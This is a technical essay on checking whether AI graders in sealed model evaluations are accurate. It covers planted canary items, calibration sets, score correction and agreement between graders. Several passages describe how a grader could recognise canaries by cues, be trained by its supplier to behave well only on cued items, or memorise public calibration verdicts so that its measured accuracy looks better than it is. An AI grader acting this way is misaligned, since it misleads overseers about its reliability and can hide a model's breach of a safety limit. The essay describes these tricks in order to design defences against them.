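Hundl and colleagues also measured how often analysts recognized planted cases. In 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center, which serves mainly the city's police, began planting made-up cases among its real ones. Its quality staff invented names and addresses, packaged the evidence as the police would, and submitted it through the usual channels. Analysts had completed 901 planted cases by the end of 2018. In 40 of these, firearms examiners knew they were being tested. Analysts identified 51 of the other 861 as planted, or about 6%.

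If a grader recognised canaries at that rate, 140 of the 149 would still count, and the chance of catching a 2% error rate would be 94%. But the rate varied widely between departments, with analysts recognising 31 of 284 seized-drug cases (11%) and 1 of 107 fingerprint comparisons.

Examiners recognised planted cases from small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, and several blood kits had consecutive case numbers. One firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and another thought that some fired evidence looked "too clean". A crowbar had fingerprints in places where normal use would not have left them. The quality staff learned to write more messily, sometimes with the wrong hand, and began to use real drugs and guns that the police had marked for destruction.

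The laboratory gave analysts a gift card for each planted case they identified and fined them $1 for a wrong guess. This encouraged them to report what they noticed, but it also made them look harder than they otherwise would have. Graders don't routinely report items they suspect are planted, so a sealed evaluation would need another way to estimate r.

The Houston figures cannot show whether recognising a planted case improved an analyst's work. The laboratory counted all 901 completed cases as satisfactory, so there were no failures to compare between the recognised cases and the rest. Its standard was also fairly generous. It counted one case as satisfactory even though the analyst had captured only part of some text messages, and it revised its procedure in response.

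### How a browser tool could identify gold questions

Crowdsourcing companies check their workers by mixing gold questions, which have known answers, in with the ordinary tasks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) showed that workers could identify gold questions by sharing information, even when the questions looked no different from the others.

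Their method detects gold questions by how often they repeat. These questions are expensive to write, so a company reuses a small set. In one of their examples, a job has 2,000 ordinary tasks, each given to three workers, and 100 gold questions. Every worker starts with a quiz of 10 gold questions. After 100 workers have taken the quiz, each gold question has appeared ten times on average, while no ordinary task can appear more than three times. The proposed browser tool turns each task into a short fingerprint and sends the fingerprint to a shared server, which counts the fingerprints and warns workers about tasks that appear unusually often. Similar tasks get similar fingerprints, so changing a few numbers in a gold question may not hide it.

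Checco and colleagues tested the idea on the logs of two real jobs in which workers had classified political texts. They simulated workers who gave their logged answers to the flagged questions and spent no time on the others. In the first job, with 336 workers and 29,594 answers, the simulated workers stayed above the 70% accuracy that the company required on gold questions. As the researchers reduced the number of gold questions or the number of answers per ordinary question, the tool eventually cut working time to about a fifth. In the second job, with 230 workers and 76,183 answers, the tool halved working time and lowered accuracy on gold questions by 4%. The researchers assumed that every worker used the tool, and the benefit shrinks if few do.

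Real people behaved better than the simulated ones. In a separate experiment, 244 workers sorted customer reviews of shoes and clothes, and some used a tool that flagged every gold question. They spent more time on the flagged questions, but their accuracy on the others did not fall. After the first three pages it was 92%, compared with 64% in a control group without the tool. When the tool missed a third of the gold questions and gave another third a low-confidence warning, neither speed nor accuracy differed detectably from the control group's. The workers knew that the tool came from the people who set the task, which may have encouraged good behaviour.

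A grader that recognizes planted items therefore does not always neglect the rest. It also has less to gain from neglecting them than a worker paid by the task. However, the people who supply the grader may have a stake in the score, and they could make it treat planted items differently based on a cue.

### Drawing canaries from the real pool

The surest way to make canaries resemble secret items is to take them from the same pool. The evaluator could prepare 1,149 items instead of 1,000 and publish a commitment that fixes them. A random draw that neither side controls would then pick 149 as canaries. Their questions, keys and rubrics would differ from the secret ones only by chance, so a special instruction in the rubrics would be about as common among the canaries as among the secret items. The drawback is that the developer gets to read 149 genuine questions.

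The tested model can supply the responses too. In a first session, the enclave runs the model on the 149 questions and shows the transcripts to both sides, who agree on the correct verdicts. In a second session, the grader judges these transcripts together with the secret ones. If the model regularly includes instructions to the grader in its answers, the canaries will contain them as well. The developer has to commit to the model's weights before seeing the questions, or it could substitute a version that behaves differently on them.

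Getting both sides to agree on the verdicts is harder. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) requires that gold questions have certain answers and follow the same format and distribution as the other questions. These requirements conflict whenever some of the real questions are debatable. If the two sides cannot agree on 30 of the 149 canaries and drop them, the remaining 119 won't measure the grader's accuracy on the equally debatable secret items, which number about 200 of the 1,000. An error rate of 10% on those items would produce 20 wrong verdicts, enough to hide a breach if they were all false fails. The parties should at least record how many canaries they dropped and why.

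Random drawing may also miss unusual cases that prewritten canaries can cover. The parties may want to use both kinds of item, and should report the results for each separately.

### Knowing the answers without steering the grader

Both sides know the canaries' correct verdicts, so they fix the grader's hash before anyone writes or draws the canaries. They should fix the grading instructions, the model's weights and the item pool at the same time.

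This does not stop a plan made in advance. A supplier could train the grader to take special care whenever it sees a certain phrase, let the parties fix the grader's hash, and later write the phrase into the canaries. Drawing the canaries at random from a fixed pool blocks this, because nobody writes canaries after the grader is fixed. If the canaries are prewritten, the other side can reword them or choose at random from a much larger set that both sides contributed to.

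The order in which the grader receives the items should also come from shared randomness. If the program grades each transcript in a separate call, with no record of the others and no item number, the grader cannot use an item's position to identify canaries. The program that adds up the results still needs the list of canaries, but it can withhold that list from the grader.

### Using each canary once

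A canary becomes less useful once the parties have seen it. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that small pools of gold questions cause problems when the questions recur and workers flag them. In a sealed evaluation, the grader cannot exchange information with other graders, but its supplier can keep the canaries from one run and train the next version of the grader on them.

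Suppose the parties keep a pool of 300 canaries and draw 149 for each run. About half of those drawn for the second run will have appeared in the first. If an updated grader has learned all the canaries used so far, the chance of catching a 2% error rate drops to 78% on the second run and 53% on the third. If the grader's hash has not changed since before the first run, it cannot have learned anything, but its verdicts on old canaries add little to what the parties already know, so they need new canaries in either case.

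### Asking a classifier to find the canaries

The parties can also test directly whether canaries can be told apart from secret items. Inside the enclave, a separate program trains a classifier on labeled examples of both, then tests it on other examples without labels. The enclave releases only the classifier's accuracy. With equal numbers of both kinds, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The result can be used to estimate r. Suppose the classifier flags 60% of the canaries and 40% of the secret items, which makes its accuracy 60%. If the grader used the same cues and judged every flagged item correctly, it would make its ordinary errors only among the remaining 40% of canaries and 60% of secret items. Its error rate on canaries would then be two-thirds of its rate on secret items, so r would be one third, and 149 canaries would give an 86% chance of detecting a 2% error rate on the secret items.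 A classifier that flagged 80% of canaries and 10% of secret items would be much more worrying, because the chance of detection would fall to about 49%.

A result near 50% is only limited evidence that the grader can't tell canaries from secret items. If the test covers 149 of each and the measured accuracy is 50%, the true accuracy could still be about 56%. A better classifier might also succeed where this one failed, so each side should be able to submit its own. No classifier of this kind will detect a grader that has memorised a list of canaries, because the items on the list need not have anything in common. Finalising the grader before drawing the canaries guards against this.

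Checco and colleagues suggest another signal, the difference in how long workers spend on gold questions and on ordinary ones. The enclave could similarly report the average length of the grader's written reasoning on canaries and on secret items. A large difference would suggest that the grader gives canaries special treatment, or that the canaries are harder or easier than the secret items. Finding no difference would prove much less, because a grader could reach better verdicts on canaries without writing more about them.

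### Choosing the canaries after grading

The grader cannot recognize the canaries if they are chosen only after it has finished grading. The enclave can grade all 1,149 transcripts, fix the verdicts with a commitment, and then draw the 149 that both sides will read. In that case r is zero, however the supplier built the grader.

The two sides must then agree on the correct verdicts after the run, and they have the same conflict of interest as they do over any opened transcript. They can at least do this before the enclave releases the grader's verdicts.

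## Running the same grader on a shared public set

If the parties know how often a grader errs in each direction, they can correct the score, so the grader does not need to be nearly perfect. They can measure these error rates with a calibration set, a public set of transcripts with agreed correct verdicts. It needs no disguise and can be much larger than a set of canaries, because each canary must either be disguised or use up one of the evaluator's genuine questions. The parties run the grader on the calibration set in the open, count the mistakes of each kind, and assume that the grader errs at the same rates on the secret items.

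### From public transcripts to a table of errors

The parties choose questions they are both willing to publish, then collect responses to them. Experts from both sides grade each response and settle any differences. The parties then commit to the grader's hash, run the grader on the whole set and publish its verdicts beside the experts' agreed grades. The set might, for example, have 400 transcripts, half of them with correct responses.

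| | Grader passed | Grader failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong responses | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The grader's sensitivity, the share of correct responses it passes, is 190 out of 200, or 0.95. Its specificity, the share of wrong responses it fails, is 180 out of 200, or 0.90. Because each rate uses only one row of the table, the public set doesn't need the same proportion of correct responses as the secret one.

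The same grader then grades the secret items, and the attestation from that run has to show the same hash. The hash should cover the grading model's weights, the grading prompt, the settings that control randomness and length, and the code that turns the grading model's written answer into a verdict. Changing any of these could alter the error rates, and the public table would then describe a different grader.

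### Correcting the score

Write θ for the true share of correct responses among the secret items, p for the share that the grader passes, s for sensitivity and t for specificity. The grader passes a share s of the correct responses and a share 1 − t of the wrong ones, so

p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − t).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + t − 1) ÷ (s + t − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

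In the running example, the grader passes 58% of the secret items. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, the corrected rate is 0.48 ÷ 0.85, or 56.5%. The grader will have made about 44 false passes and 28 false fails, an error rate of 7%. This is far above the 2% that the canaries had to rule out, but the parties can still use the score because they know roughly how many errors are false passes and how many are false fails.

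The denominator, s + t − 1, measures how much the grader's verdicts depend on whether the response is correct. It is zero for a grader that tosses a coin, so that grader's score cannot be corrected. If it is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the score becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

Even with a good grader, the answer depends heavily on the measured rates. If sensitivity on the secret items is really 0.85, the true rate is 0.48 ÷ 0.75, or 64%, and the model is 40 items over the limit. A sensitivity of 0.90 would put it exactly at the limit, so a drop of five points from the public figure is enough to hide a breach.

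Chance alone can produce part of such a gap. With 200 transcripts in each row, the standard error (the typical size of sampling error) is about 1.5 points for sensitivity and 2.1 points for specificity. These errors together give the corrected rate a 95% range of 53.5% to 59.4%. The number of grading errors on the 1,000 secret items also varies by chance, which widens the range to 53.0% to 59.9%. The model therefore appears to be within the limit by a very small margin, if the error rates are the same on both sets.

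### Why the error rates may not carry over

Attestation can prove that the same program graded both sets, but that program can have different error rates on them. Suppose the grader is better at recognising correct responses when they are short. On the public set it passes 175 of 180 short correct responses and 15 of 20 long ones, or 190 of 200 overall, a sensitivity of 0.95. If its pass rates for short and long correct responses are the same on the secret set, but 55% of the correct responses there are long, its sensitivity falls to 0.85.

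Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of the error that results. They study agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps and use tools along the way, and they call the record of those steps a trajectory. Their theorem assumes that the judge treats every agent alike: for a given kind of trajectory, and a given true outcome, its chance of returning "pass" is the same whichever agent produced it. Even then, the corrected rate differs from the true one, however much data the parties collect, by

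[θ(s\* − s) + (1 − θ)(t − t\*)] ÷ (s + t − 1),

where s and t are the rates on the calibration set and s\* and t\* are the rates on the new agent's trajectories. In the running example, with θ at 0.64 and specificity unchanged, this is 0.64 × (0.85 − 0.95) ÷ 0.85, or −7.5 points. It accounts for the whole gap between 64% and 56.5%.

The size of the calibration set does not appear in the formula. If the parties collect ten times as many public transcripts from the same unrepresentative source, they will estimate the grader's error rate more precisely on that source, but not on the secret items. The formula's two terms can also cancel. If the grader is worse at recognising both correct and wrong responses on the secret items than on the public ones, the extra false fails and false passes partly offset each other, and the corrected score may be about right by luck.

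Ameur and colleagues cite AgentRewardBench to show that the problem may be large in practice. This benchmark by Lù and colleagues (2025) contains trajectories of agents using websites, with verdicts from experts and automatic judges. The sensitivity of three automatic judges fell steeply as trajectories got longer.

| Judge | Sensitivity, shortest third | Sensitivity, long or cut-off trajectories |
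|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.840 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.876 | 0.477 |

One analysis corrected each agent's score using error rates measured on the other agents, and the corrected scores ranged from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low. Ameur and colleagues take this analysis from earlier work on the benchmark's public data but give no reference for that work. They treat the analysis as a reason to study the problem, not as new evidence. They also note that it does not show that length itself causes the drop, since long trajectories may belong to harder tasks.

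If the figures are right, all three judges marked most of the successful long trajectories as failures. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict would make this worse. If three calls were independent and every trajectory in a group had the same chance of a pass, the GPT-4o judge's sensitivity would rise from 88% to 96% on the short trajectories and fall from 36% to 30% on the long ones. A majority vote reduces random variation in a judge's verdicts, but it also makes the judge's more likely verdict even more frequent.

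Ameur and colleagues ran a simulation 250 times with four agents and partly synthetic data. They applied the Rogan-Gladen correction using the grader's exact average error rates on the calibration trajectories, so any remaining error came from applying those averages to different agents. For the worst-affected agent, the corrected rate was still biased by 24.5 points. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and the correction did not rank the four agents correctly in any run. When they used the exact error rates for each kind of trajectory instead of the averages, the mean error fell from 16.8 points to 1.8, and the intervals contained the true rate 93.9% of the time.

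The size of these failures depends on how different the simulated agents were, so the parties cannot use them to predict the bias in a real evaluation. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing on real agents with live judges. But the theorem does not depend on the simulation, and in the running example a much smaller shift would be enough.

### What makes a public set suitable

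There is also a good case for calibration. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to certify a model with an imperfect judge while controlling the risk of approving one that is over the limit. Experts and the judge both grade a small set of responses, which gives the judge's error rates. The method uses these rates to calculate the score that the judge would give a model exactly at the limit. It then subtracts a safety margin to set the threshold, and a model passes only if it scores below that. The margin allows for chance variation in both measured error rates and in the large set graded only by the judge.

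In the running example, a model that answered 60% of the questions correctly would have an expected score of 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40, or 61%. Limiting the risk of wrongly approving a model to 5% requires a safety margin of 3.3 points, so the threshold is 57.7%. The model's score of 580 is slightly too high, since the developer needed 577 or lower. This test is stricter than the range calculated earlier because Feng and colleagues treat the 1,000 items as a sample from a wider population of questions and test the model's rate on that whole population. A calibration set of 4,000 transcripts would raise the threshold to 58.4%, and the model would pass. Further calibration data would raise the threshold almost no further, since it would be 58.5% even if the error rates were known perfectly.

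Feng and colleagues prove that their test keeps the risk of wrongly approving a model within the chosen level, and report that experiments on offensive comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot responses agreed with the theory. The proof assumes that the labelled set and the judged set are both independent random draws from the same population of questions and responses. This assumption rules out the problem that the transport theorem describes, so the two results do not conflict.

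This condition is hard to meet in a sealed evaluation. The public questions have to come from the same pool as the secret ones, and the responses have to come from the tested model, or at least from one that writes and makes mistakes in the same way. As with canaries, dropping the disputed items would leave an easier set. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, similarly calls for validating language-model judges against human judgements on a "representative sample".

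The simplest way to meet the condition is for the evaluator to write 1,400 questions and publish a random 400, which the tested model then answers publicly. In a test of a dangerous skill, though, the parties may not want to publish correct answers. They may have to use milder public questions, and the model's responses to those may be shorter, plainer or easier to judge.

### Matching by length, topic and difficulty

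If a random split is impossible, the parties can sort both sets into types and correct each type separately. The two sets can then have different mixes of types, but the parties must still assume that, within each type, the grader errs at the same rates on public and secret transcripts.

Suppose half of the secret transcripts are long. The grader that is weaker on long responses has a specificity of 0.90 on both long and short responses.

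| | Short | Long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret transcripts | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Passed by the grader | 301 | 279 | 580 |
| Sensitivity on the public set | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Corrected number of correct responses, by length | 288 | 352 | 640 |

The single correction, which uses only the last column, gives 565. Correcting the two lengths separately gives 640 and reveals the breach. The enclave can do this calculation and release only the corrected total, so neither side learns how the model did on each type of question.

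Length is the easiest feature to match, because a program can measure it. Topic matters because a grader may be more accurate on chemistry than on law, but here too the developer has to trust the evaluator's labels for the secret items. Difficulty is harder to define, and easy public questions would make the grader seem more accurate than it is, just as tidy canaries do. The parties could estimate difficulty, for example, by how often a few public models answer each question correctly, and have the enclave compute this for both sets.

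Matching also has to cover features that nobody thought of. If the grader struggles with unusual notation and the parties match only on length and topic, the error rates will still be wrong within each type. Matching on more features makes this less likely, but it also divides the calibration set into smaller groups. In the example above, the sensitivity of 0.75 comes from only 20 long correct responses, so the corrected figure of 352 has a margin of error of about 100 items in either direction.

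Ameur and colleagues measured this drawback in a second simulation. They sorted trajectories into 48 types, using four lengths, four task families and three levels of tool use. They counted a type as covered if the calibration set had at least five successes and five failures of that type, and used the overall error rates for the rest.

| Calibration labels | Share of the new agent's trajectories covered | Average error of the corrected rate |
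|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20.9% | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 | 42.1% | 15.8 points |
| 2,400 | 64.3% | 11.9 points |
| 4,800 | 80.5% | 7.7 points |

Even with 4,800 expert labels, the average error was almost four times the 2-point gap between a score of 580 and the limit. Labelling a random sample of the new agent's own trajectories, as a spot check does, reduced the error to about 2 points. The calibration trajectories in this simulation did not match the new agent's mix of types. If the parties built a public set type by type, they would need fewer labels for the same coverage, but they would have to know in advance which types the tested model will produce.

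When some types have no usable calibration data, the parties can report a range instead of a single figure. They correct the results for the types they can, then calculate the total twice, once counting every response of the other types as wrong and once counting every one as right. In a worked example by Ameur and colleagues, the types with calibration data contributed 44.5 points and the types without it made up 20% of the trajectories, so the true rate, which was 52.5%, had to lie between 44.5% and 64.5%. Applying the error rates from short trajectories to the rest gave 43.1%, which is below that range. A range 20 points wide would rarely settle whether a model has breached a limit, but the parties would at least see that their public set is inadequate.

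### AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts

AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark from which AVERI took its prompts, already uses a similar design. It tests how often a chatbot's responses break a written standard. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 prompts, one for practice and one for official tests. MLCommons drew both at random from the same pool, with 1,000 prompts per set for each of 12 kinds of hazard. According to MLCommons, a chatbot should get similar scores on both.

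The same evaluator, a group of language models whose verdicts a program combines, scores the official test and the online practice test. The developer can see how the evaluator classified each practice response, but receives only the grades from an official test. A developer could therefore have people regrade its practice responses, calculate the evaluator's error rates for its own chatbot, and apply them to the official score. The two tests would match unusually closely because their questions come from the same pool and the same chatbot answers them. The offline practice test would not work for this because it uses an openly available evaluator, such as Llama Guard, instead of the private one.

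The design has no attestation, so a developer has to trust MLCommons that the same version of the evaluator graded both tests. MLCommons keeps the evaluator secret because developers could otherwise build it into their chatbots as a filter and get a perfect score. If the evaluator ran in an enclave, a signed hash could show that the same version graded both tests without revealing the evaluator.

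Ghosh and colleagues call evaluator error the largest source of error they have observed in AILuminate. They designed the evaluator to miss as few harmful responses as possible, and they say it therefore has a high rate of false alarms, though they give no figure. MLCommons gives figures for version 0.5 of a newer, related benchmark, which tests whether chatbots resist attempts to get round their safeguards. That benchmark's evaluator classified 17.1% of the harmful responses as safe and 29.7% of the safe ones as harmful. These are not error rates for AILuminate. MLCommons plans better evaluators and larger calibration sets for the newer benchmark.

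Those figures illustrate the danger of applying average error rates to a particular system. If a harmful response counts as a positive, the grader's sensitivity is 0.829 and its specificity is 0.703. If those rates held for every chatbot, one that never gave a harmful response would still have 29.7% of its responses graded harmful. If a cautious chatbot that mostly refuses had only 5% graded harmful, the Rogan-Gladen correction would put its true rate at minus 46%. The parties could tell from this impossible result that the error rates do not fit the system, probably because a flat refusal is much easier to classify than a long answer on a dangerous subject. With less extreme numbers, the corrected rate would look plausible and could still be wrong.

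AILuminate grades most chatbots by comparing them with a reference system. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this substantially reduces the effect of false alarms, because the same bias affects the reference. By the transport theorem, this is true only to the extent that the two systems produce similar responses. A chatbot that discusses sensitive subjects carefully may trigger more false alarms than a reference system that refuses, and so get a worse grade for equally safe behaviour.

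### Graders trained on the public set

Anyone can train on a public set, including the supplier of the grader. Machine-learning researchers call this contamination, and it is why evaluators keep the questions they use to test models private. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a case in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of 10 recent ones, which suggests that it remembered the older ones. The paper recommends that benchmarks keep their questions and answer keys private but publish their design and the evidence that it works. The transcripts and verdicts in a calibration set, however, have to be public because both sides need to see them.

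A grader that has memorised some of the public verdicts will make fewer mistakes on the public set than on the secret one. Suppose its real sensitivity is 0.85, but it has memorised the verdicts on two-thirds of the correct public responses. It will pass all of those and 85% of the rest, which gives a measured sensitivity of 0.95. With these numbers, the model in the running example goes undetected even though it is 40 items over the limit. This can happen without the supplier intending it, because a language model's training text may include the public set.

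AILuminate's evaluator may be more accurate on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones. MLCommons warns developers not to train their chatbots on the practice prompts, but Ghosh and colleagues tuned parts of the evaluator on several systems' responses to them, each labelled by three human raters. This was a sensible way to build an evaluator for a known set of prompts. However, a developer that measured the evaluator's errors on the practice test could underestimate its errors on the official one. Ghosh and colleagues do not report errors on the two tests separately.

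The usual safeguard is to tune on one set of data and measure on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this when choosing the tested model's prompts and settings, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in that work. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. The same separation makes sense for a grader. If the parties adjust the grading prompt until it does well on all 400 public transcripts, they no longer have an unbiased measure of the grader's error rates, even if nobody has trained the grading model.

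Separation within a public set is not enough once the whole set has been online for a year. As with canaries, the parties have to fix the grader's hash before they publish the transcripts, because a new version of the grader may have learned them. The parties can test for this by writing a small fresh set to the same specification and comparing the results. With 100 fresh correct responses alongside the original 200, they would detect a drop in sensitivity from 95% to 85% about three times in four. If they find a drop, they should use the rates from the fresh transcripts and stop using the old transcripts.

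## Releasing agreement figures between two graders

The parties can also test the grading on the secret transcripts by running two graders on them and releasing how often their verdicts match. Each side supplies one grader and fixes its hash before the run. The enclave runs both graders on every secret transcript and releases a two-by-two table of their verdicts, or a summary of it. Nobody needs to know the correct verdicts, and neither side reads any of the items.

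The parties have to decide in advance which grader's verdicts count as the official score, because afterwards each side would prefer the grader that favoured it. In the running example, suppose each grader passes 580 of the 1,000 items and they disagree on 40.

| | Evaluator's grader passed | Evaluator's grader failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's grader passed | 560 | 20 | 580 |
| Developer's grader failed | 20 | 400 | 420 |
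| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the two verdicts match, here 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. Some verdicts would match even if the graders' decisions had nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c),

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected from two unrelated graders with the same pass rates. Unrelated graders that each pass 58% of items would both pass 0.58 × 0.58 of them and both fail 0.42 × 0.42, which makes c about 0.513. Kappa is then 0.447 ÷ 0.487, or about 0.92.

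Suppose instead that each grader passes 95% of the items and they again disagree on 40. Unrelated graders would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa is 0.055 ÷ 0.095, or about 0.58. Kappa is one minus the ratio of actual disagreements to the number expected from unrelated graders. That expected number is 487 at a 58% pass rate but only 95 at a 95% pass rate, so kappa drops because the same 40 disagreements rise from 8% of the expected number to 42%. Each grader now fails 50 items, but only 30 of them are the same, so a fail from one grader does not reliably predict a fail from the other.

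For a hidden breach, though, the number of wrong verdicts matters, and 40 disagreements support the same conclusion about that number whether the pass rate is 58% or 95%. Kappa alone does not give the number of disagreements. A kappa of 0.92 means 40 disagreements at a 58% pass rate and 8 at a 95% pass rate.

Both summaries also hide the direction of the disagreements. If the developer's grader passed 560 items and the evaluator's passed the same 560 plus 40 more, agreement would still be 96% and kappa would still be 0.92, but only the evaluator's grader would have found a breach. The parties should therefore release the whole table if they can accept what it discloses.

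### What disagreement proves

When there are only two possible verdicts and the graders differ on an item, exactly one of them is wrong. If they differ on D items and are both wrong on S items, they make D + 2S errors in total. So if they differ on 40 items, they made at least 40 errors between them, and one of them made at least 20. This is true for any graders and any questions, as long as every response has one correct verdict.

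Twenty errors are enough to hide a breach at a score of 580, so the table proves that the parties can't rely on both graders being accurate enough. It doesn't show which grader is worse or whether its errors are false passes or false fails. If the graders share no mistakes, the 560 responses that both passed are correct and the 400 that both failed are wrong. The true number of correct responses is then between 560 and 600, and the model has breached the limit only if all 40 disputed responses are correct.

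There is no matching upper bound, because the table puts no useful limit on S. Suppose that half of the disputed responses are correct, and so are 20 of the 400 that both graders failed. The true number correct is then 600, but the table is the same. Even perfect agreement would not limit S, since two graders that wrongly failed the same 20 responses and agreed on the rest would have a kappa of 1. An error in the answer key could easily cause this, because both graders use the same key.

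### Consistency tests without an answer key

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a general test. The user sets a requirement, for example that every grader must be right more than half the time on each kind of item. The test checks, for every possible make-up of the answer key, whether all the graders could meet the requirement given the observed counts. If no make-up allows this, at least one grader has fallen short, and the test raises an alarm. The alarm uses only arithmetic, so it is never false if a valid key exists.

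His example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a grader says which of two chatbot answers is better or declares a tie. The first grader preferred answer A 5 times and answer B 10 times, and declared 10 ties. The second preferred A 4 times and B 18 times, and declared 3 ties. Suppose each grader must be right on more than two-thirds of the comparisons in which A was really better, and likewise for B and for true ties. If both graders meet this target, A was really better in at most 5 comparisons, because the second grader chose it only 4 times. There were at most 4 true ties, because the second grader declared only 3. B was really better in at most 14 comparisons, because the first grader chose it only 10 times. These limits add up to 23, but there were 25 comparisons, so at least one grader must have missed the target.

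*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives a much lower threshold for these counts, reporting that any requirement above 46% would trigger the alarm. This appears to be a mistake, because if A was really better 6 times and B 15 times, with 4 ties, both graders could have been right on at least two-thirds of the cases of each kind.

The method also works for pass/fail verdicts. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024), three language models graded a fourth model's arithmetic. Two of them, Mistral-Large and GPT-4-Turbo, disagreed so often that they could not both have met the requirement, no matter how many answers were actually correct. In the running example, the 40 disagreements would raise the alarm if the parties required both graders to be right on more than 98% of items.

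The alarm cannot identify the grader at fault, and grades may be wrong even when it doesn't go off, because the graders may share a mistake. Corrada-Emmanuel adds that the answer key may be wrong and suggests treating it as one more test taker. A sealed evaluation could use this idea to help a developer that cannot read the key. For questions with short answers, a strong model could answer the secret questions inside the enclave, and the enclave could report how often the model's answers contradict the key. Frequent contradictions would show that the model or the key is unreliable, but not which one.

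### Estimating accuracy from three graders

To estimate accuracy, rather than just detect a possible problem, the parties need an assumption about how mistakes arise. *How To Grade a Test Without Knowing the Answers* (Bachrach, Minka and colleagues, 2012) presents a statistical model that infers the correct answers to a test, the difficulty of each question and the ability of each participant from the responses alone, and tests it on completed IQ questionnaires. The model assumes that people who don't know an answer pick one at random. Wrong answers are then spread across the options, so several able people choosing the same answer is good evidence that it is right. Adding some known answers improved the results, much as canaries would.

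Ameur and colleagues make a similar assumption for three pass-or-fail graders. They assume that the graders' errors are independent given the transcript's features and true status, so among correct responses of the same type, one grader's false fail does not make another's more likely. They also assume that each grader does better than chance. Under these assumptions, the three graders' verdicts are enough to work out both the true rate and each grader's error rates.

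As before, θ is the true share of correct responses, here within one type of transcript. Write v for θ(1 − θ) and J for a grader's s + t − 1, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen correction. The calculation uses two quantities that the enclave can compute from the verdicts:

- The covariance c₁₂ is the share of transcripts that graders 1 and 2 both pass, minus the product of their pass rates. Under independence it equals vJ₁J₂, and the other two pairs follow the same pattern.
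- The third moment T comes from giving each verdict a value of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail and subtracting that grader's pass rate. T is the average product of the three results, and under independence it equals v(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃.

Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels every J and leaves a number r that depends only on θ, with v = 1 ÷ (r + 4). Suppose all three graders have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, and 60% of the responses are correct. Each covariance is then 0.173, T is −0.029 and r is 0.167. This gives v = 0.24, so the true rate must be 40% or 60%, and the negative T shows that it is 60%. Two graders are not enough because their verdicts give only three numbers (two pass rates and a covariance) for five unknowns.

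The independence assumption often fails. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of public data, which they did not rerun. For trajectories with the same true outcome and similar length, it found dependence of 0.41 to 0.70 between judges, where independence would give zero. Two of the judges used the same underlying model.

In their own example, where the judges share errors, the formula estimated the rate at 50.2% when the true rate was 52.5%. That error is larger than the 2-point gap between a score of 580 and the limit. When they allowed for the amount of dependence they had simulated, they could only place the rate between 41.3% and 59.7%. In another simulation, the average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as dependence grew to 0.231, whereas having people check a random 10% of the trajectories kept it below 1 point. The parties cannot estimate the dependence from the three graders'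 verdicts, so they must use other information to set a limit on it.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Error correlation measures how much two graders' mistakes tend to fall on the same items. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the graders are wrong on exactly the same items. If the two graders in the running example have equal error rates, the correlation determines how many errors each made, given their 40 disagreements.

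| Error correlation | Wrong verdicts by each grader | Items both get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Fewer than 1 |
| 0.07 | 22 | 2 |
| 0.42 | 36 | 16 |
| 0.56 | 48 | 28 |

At a correlation of 0.56, the shared errors alone could hide a breach if most of them were false fails.

Recent measurements for language models are often in the upper part of this range. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, counting the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average error correlation was 0.391. By a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer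 than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli chose many items that divide people, so graders should do better with a clear rubric, but the difficulty of the items explained only a small part of the shortfall.

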